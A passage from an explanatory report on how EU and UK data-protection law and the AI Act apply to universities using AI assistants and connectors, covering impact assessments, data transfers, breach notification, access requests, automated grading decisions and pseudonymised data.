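- the ability to take actions automatically.

This rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its last item is wider because the AEPD also counts actions such as changing the agent's own memory. The rule would therefore apply to an assistant that reads essays, can see students' records and can enter grades, even if it can't send anything to an outsider, and a person would have to supervise its actions. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point for cybersecurity, so an agent that meets it can still break other data-protection rules, for example by using out-of-date records.

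### Impact assessments

A *data protection impact assessment* is a written study of the risks to people and the measures that would reduce them. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. An institution uses it to decide whether to enable a connector, and with which tools.

The AEPD says that using an agent doesn't automatically require a data protection impact assessment; it depends on the agent and the task. A university that already has an assessment for a task should review it when it adds an agent. Under European guidelines, two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include using new technology, scoring people, handling sensitive data and handling data about people who have less power than the organisation. The narrow reminder might not need a full assessment, but an assistant that reads students' mail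 or assesses their work probably would.

The university should repeat the assessment when a connector gains new abilities. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector could at first read mail but not send it. It can now send mail too, so an assessment from early 2026 wouldn't cover its present risks.

Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 in 2021 over software that monitored students during remote exams. It found an inadequate impact assessment and faults in how the university informed students, used biometric data and transferred data to the United States. The software was more intrusive than an essay reminder, but the university, not the software company, paid the fine.

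### Transfers abroad

When a European university sends students' records to an AI company in the United States, it needs a legal basis for the transfer as well as for the task. It can rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework if the company has joined it. It can also use a set of standard contract clauses, together with an assessment of whether US law would undermine them.

The EU's General Court upheld the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. A university that relies on the framework should have a fallback, because the Court of Justice has struck down both of its predecessors.

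The UK has its own extension to the framework. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also changed the UK's general test, so that protection in the other country must not be "materially lower" than in the UK. This appears to allow more difference than the EU's requirement of "essentially equivalent" protection, though how much will depend on how regulators and courts apply it.

Permissions determine which servers the assistant may call and from where. Choosing European storage for the assistant covers only part of the data's route, because a third-party MCP server may be in another country. The rules on international data transfers may also apply if support staff can open the data from abroad. An administrator can check each server if only listed ones are allowed, but not if lecturers can add any server they find.

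### Breach notification

A personal data breach includes accidental disclosure as well as theft, so the reminder with 23 visible addresses counts as one. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. A list of late essays might not meet either threshold, but if the message mentioned a student's illness, the university would probably have to notify the regulator. It must keep its own record of every breach.

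A processor has to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Asana took twelve days to notify customers of the fault in its MCP server. For a university using that server, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach to the regulator would probably have started with Asana's message, although its students' data might have been at risk long before then.

If a lecturer uses a personal account, the provider is likely to send its breach warning to the lecturer. If the lecturer is on leave or ignores the email, the university may not learn of the breach. This is a practical reason to allow connectors only through university-managed accounts. The university also needs a way to find out which records a token reached, because it can't assess the risk to students without knowing whose data the agent read.

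### Access and erasure requests

Students can ask the university for a copy of their personal data, and the university normally has a month to respond. A request can cover chats, logs and an agent's saved memory as well as the student's record in Canvas. The AEPD says that an agent's memory and logs must be designed from the start to handle requests to access, correct or erase personal data, and objections to its processing. When setting permissions, the university has to decide whether the agent may keep any data after it finishes a task.

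For the narrow reminder, the university could search its server's log by student code. A lecturer's private chat history is much harder to search, and the university might not know it exists. OpenAI's agents that keep working between conversations are even harder to search, because the university couldn't easily show a student what such an agent had stored about them or delete one item without resetting the whole agent.

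The student's right to see who has opened a record is limited. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a request from a man who was both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. The court held that he could learn when and why the bank had consulted his data, but not normally the names of staff acting on its instructions. A student could therefore ask when and why the university's assistant read their record. The university could often withhold the lecturer's name, though in a course with one lecturer the student could probably work it out. The AEPD notes that an access request may also cover the prompts.

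UK law now requires an organisation to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search when someone asks for their personal data. This helps a university with thousands of staff chats, but it's a weak excuse if the university chose a tool it can't search.

In October 2025, Austria's regulator decided a complaint about Microsoft 365 Education that the privacy group noyb had brought for a pupil. Microsoft had referred the pupil's access request to the school, but the regulator found that Microsoft had failed to give full access. The case shows how a student can be caught between an institution that can't see the data and a company that says the institution should answer. A contract that states who will search which system, and how quickly, reduces this risk.

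A student usually can't make a university erase a mark it needs to keep. But if a copy of that mark remains in a lecturer's chat from last term and no longer serves any purpose, the student has a much stronger case for having the copy deleted.

Correcting errors can be difficult too. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a possible tenant on incorrect information and then draws further conclusions from it. If an assistant wrongly recorded an essay as missing in Canvas and saved a note that the student "often submits late", correcting the Canvas record would leave the note unchanged.

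### Automated decisions

EU and UK law have special rules for decisions that an automated system makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation can make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation must also protect the person's rights. If it relies on a contract or consent, this includes letting the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

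Adding a person at the end of an automated process doesn't necessarily avoid the rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic.

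Lawyers can read the SCHUFA ruling narrowly or broadly when an AI assistant drafts a grade. On the narrow reading, the court was preventing a company that produces a score from avoiding responsibility when a different company uses it. The same university employs the lecturer and uses the assistant, so the decision is the lecturer's. On the broad reading, the draft grade is itself a decision if lecturers nearly always accept it. It is safer for a university to plan for the broad reading, because the effect on the student is the same under both.

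The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can generally make these decisions on any ordinary lawful basis except the new *recognised legitimate interests* basis. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits, closer to the old rule, remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive data.

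The UK rules are a large change for a public university, which could now let software make some decisions as part of its public task if it had the required safeguards. Under EU law, it would first need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent that allowed the decision. The ICO planned to consult during 2026 on new guidance about automated decisions.

### Flagging a student or drafting a grade

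These rules apply only if the effect on the student is significant. The AEPD looks for an effect on the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, a lasting impact, or exclusion and discrimination. The table applies both versions of the law to five possible actions.

| What the agent does | EU law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an essay reminder | Outside the rules, because the effect is small | Same |
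| Flags a student as struggling; an adviser looks into it and decides whether to call | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Flags a student, and the system automatically removes them from the course | Inside; needs a contract, law or explicit consent | Inside; allowed with safeguards, with stricter limits if it uses sensitive data |
| Drafts a grade; the lecturer reads the essay and sets the mark | Outside | Outside |
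| Drafts 180 grades; the lecturer approves them all in two minutes | Probably inside if the marks matter | Probably inside, because the review isn't meaningful |

Whether a mark has a significant effect on a student depends on its consequences. The mark for a quiz worth 2% of a course is unlikely to have one, while the mark for an essay that decides whether the student passes probably does.

If an adviser uses an agent's flag to offer help and the university later uses the same flag to decide who gets a scholarship, the university needs to assess that more serious use separately. If the flag relies on messages about depression, the rules on health data apply even when a human makes the final decision.

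Withholding an assistant's permission to change grades is useful because a person then has to enter each mark. It doesn't settle the legal question of whether that person meaningfully reviewed the marks, since a lecturer can copy 180 suggested marks into Canvas without opening an essay. A university that wants to show meaningful review could ask lecturers to write their own mark before seeing the assistant's, and could check how often the two differ. If lecturers accept every suggestion, the university should investigate, although a very accurate assistant would produce the same pattern.

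Actions outside the automated-decision rules can still do harm. The AEPD points out that an agent with permission to send email can breach confidentiality without making any decision about a person. It advises designing certain actions so that people can reverse them, which is possible for a draft grade but not for a message that 23 students have read.

### The AI Act's education rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and applies alongside the GDPR. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, determine the level of education a person can access, or detect cheating in tests. The list probably covers an assistant for grading essays, but not one that sends essay reminders.

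The main duties for these systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For education, among other fields, the new starting date is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Some systems already on the market by then will have a grace period.

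Once the duties apply, a university using a high-risk system will have to tell students when the system helps make decisions about them, and assign trained people to oversee it. The university will also have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, far longer than OpenAI keeps its compliance log files.

It isn't clear how these rules will apply to a general assistant. On one reading, ChatGPT or Claude is high-risk only if its provider intends it for grading. But an organisation that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of a user. A university that builds a grading tool on a general model could be in that position. It is less clear whether one lecturer's request to "mark this essay" has the same effect.

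The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A university might argue that a draft grade is preparation for the lecturer's decision. The exemption does not apply if the system *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour. A student could argue that assessing their performance is profiling.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text alone. An assistant that searches emails for distress would therefore probably be outside the ban, but it would still have to meet the GDPR's rules on health data.

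### Whether coded data is still personal data

The codes that the narrow reminder gives the model are still personal data for the university, because it can match them to students. They are personal data for the AI provider only if the provider could reasonably identify the students.

The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key linking codes to names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

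The court decided three points that matter here:

- A person's opinions are information about that person, so a comment doesn't stop relating to its author when someone removes the name.
- Pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying people.
- The SRB still had to tell people about the recipient when it collected the data, because the data was personal from the SRB's point of view.

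The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does. A university using codes should therefore still tell students that an AI provider receives the codes.

Lawyers disagree more about the provider's own duties. Some argue that the codes aren't personal data for a provider that can't identify anyone, so the GDPR doesn't apply to its use of them. Others argue that a provider working on the university's behalf handles the university's personal data and needs a processor contract, even if it can't identify any students. A contract is a small burden for the university and protects it under either view. It can also forbid the provider from trying to identify students, which strengthens the argument that the codes aren't personal data for the provider.

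If the lecturer pastes the class list into the same chat, or connects the mailbox to the same assistant, the provider may then be able to match codes to names. An essay can also identify its author even without a name on it. The court's ruling is therefore more helpful for the reminder server, which sends only a code and the fact that an essay is missing, than for a tool that sends whole essays with the names removed.

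### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. One would state in the definition of personal data that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify anyone from it. National governments opposed this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds separate rules on pseudonymisation.

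The difference could matter when an AI provider sends coded data to another company that can match the codes to students. Under the Commission's wording, the data would be personal only for that other company. According to an explanatory passage in a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the data can become personal for the provider as well. That would give the provider a reason to check who receives the codes, although the negotiators may still change the text.

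The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 on automated decisions. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that national governments appeared to have removed that change from their draft. Another proposal would extend the deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects this to make very little difference to most companies, because early reports contain few details.

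None of these changes to the GDPR is law. Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the governments. Parliament's talks have paused because of a split within the largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.
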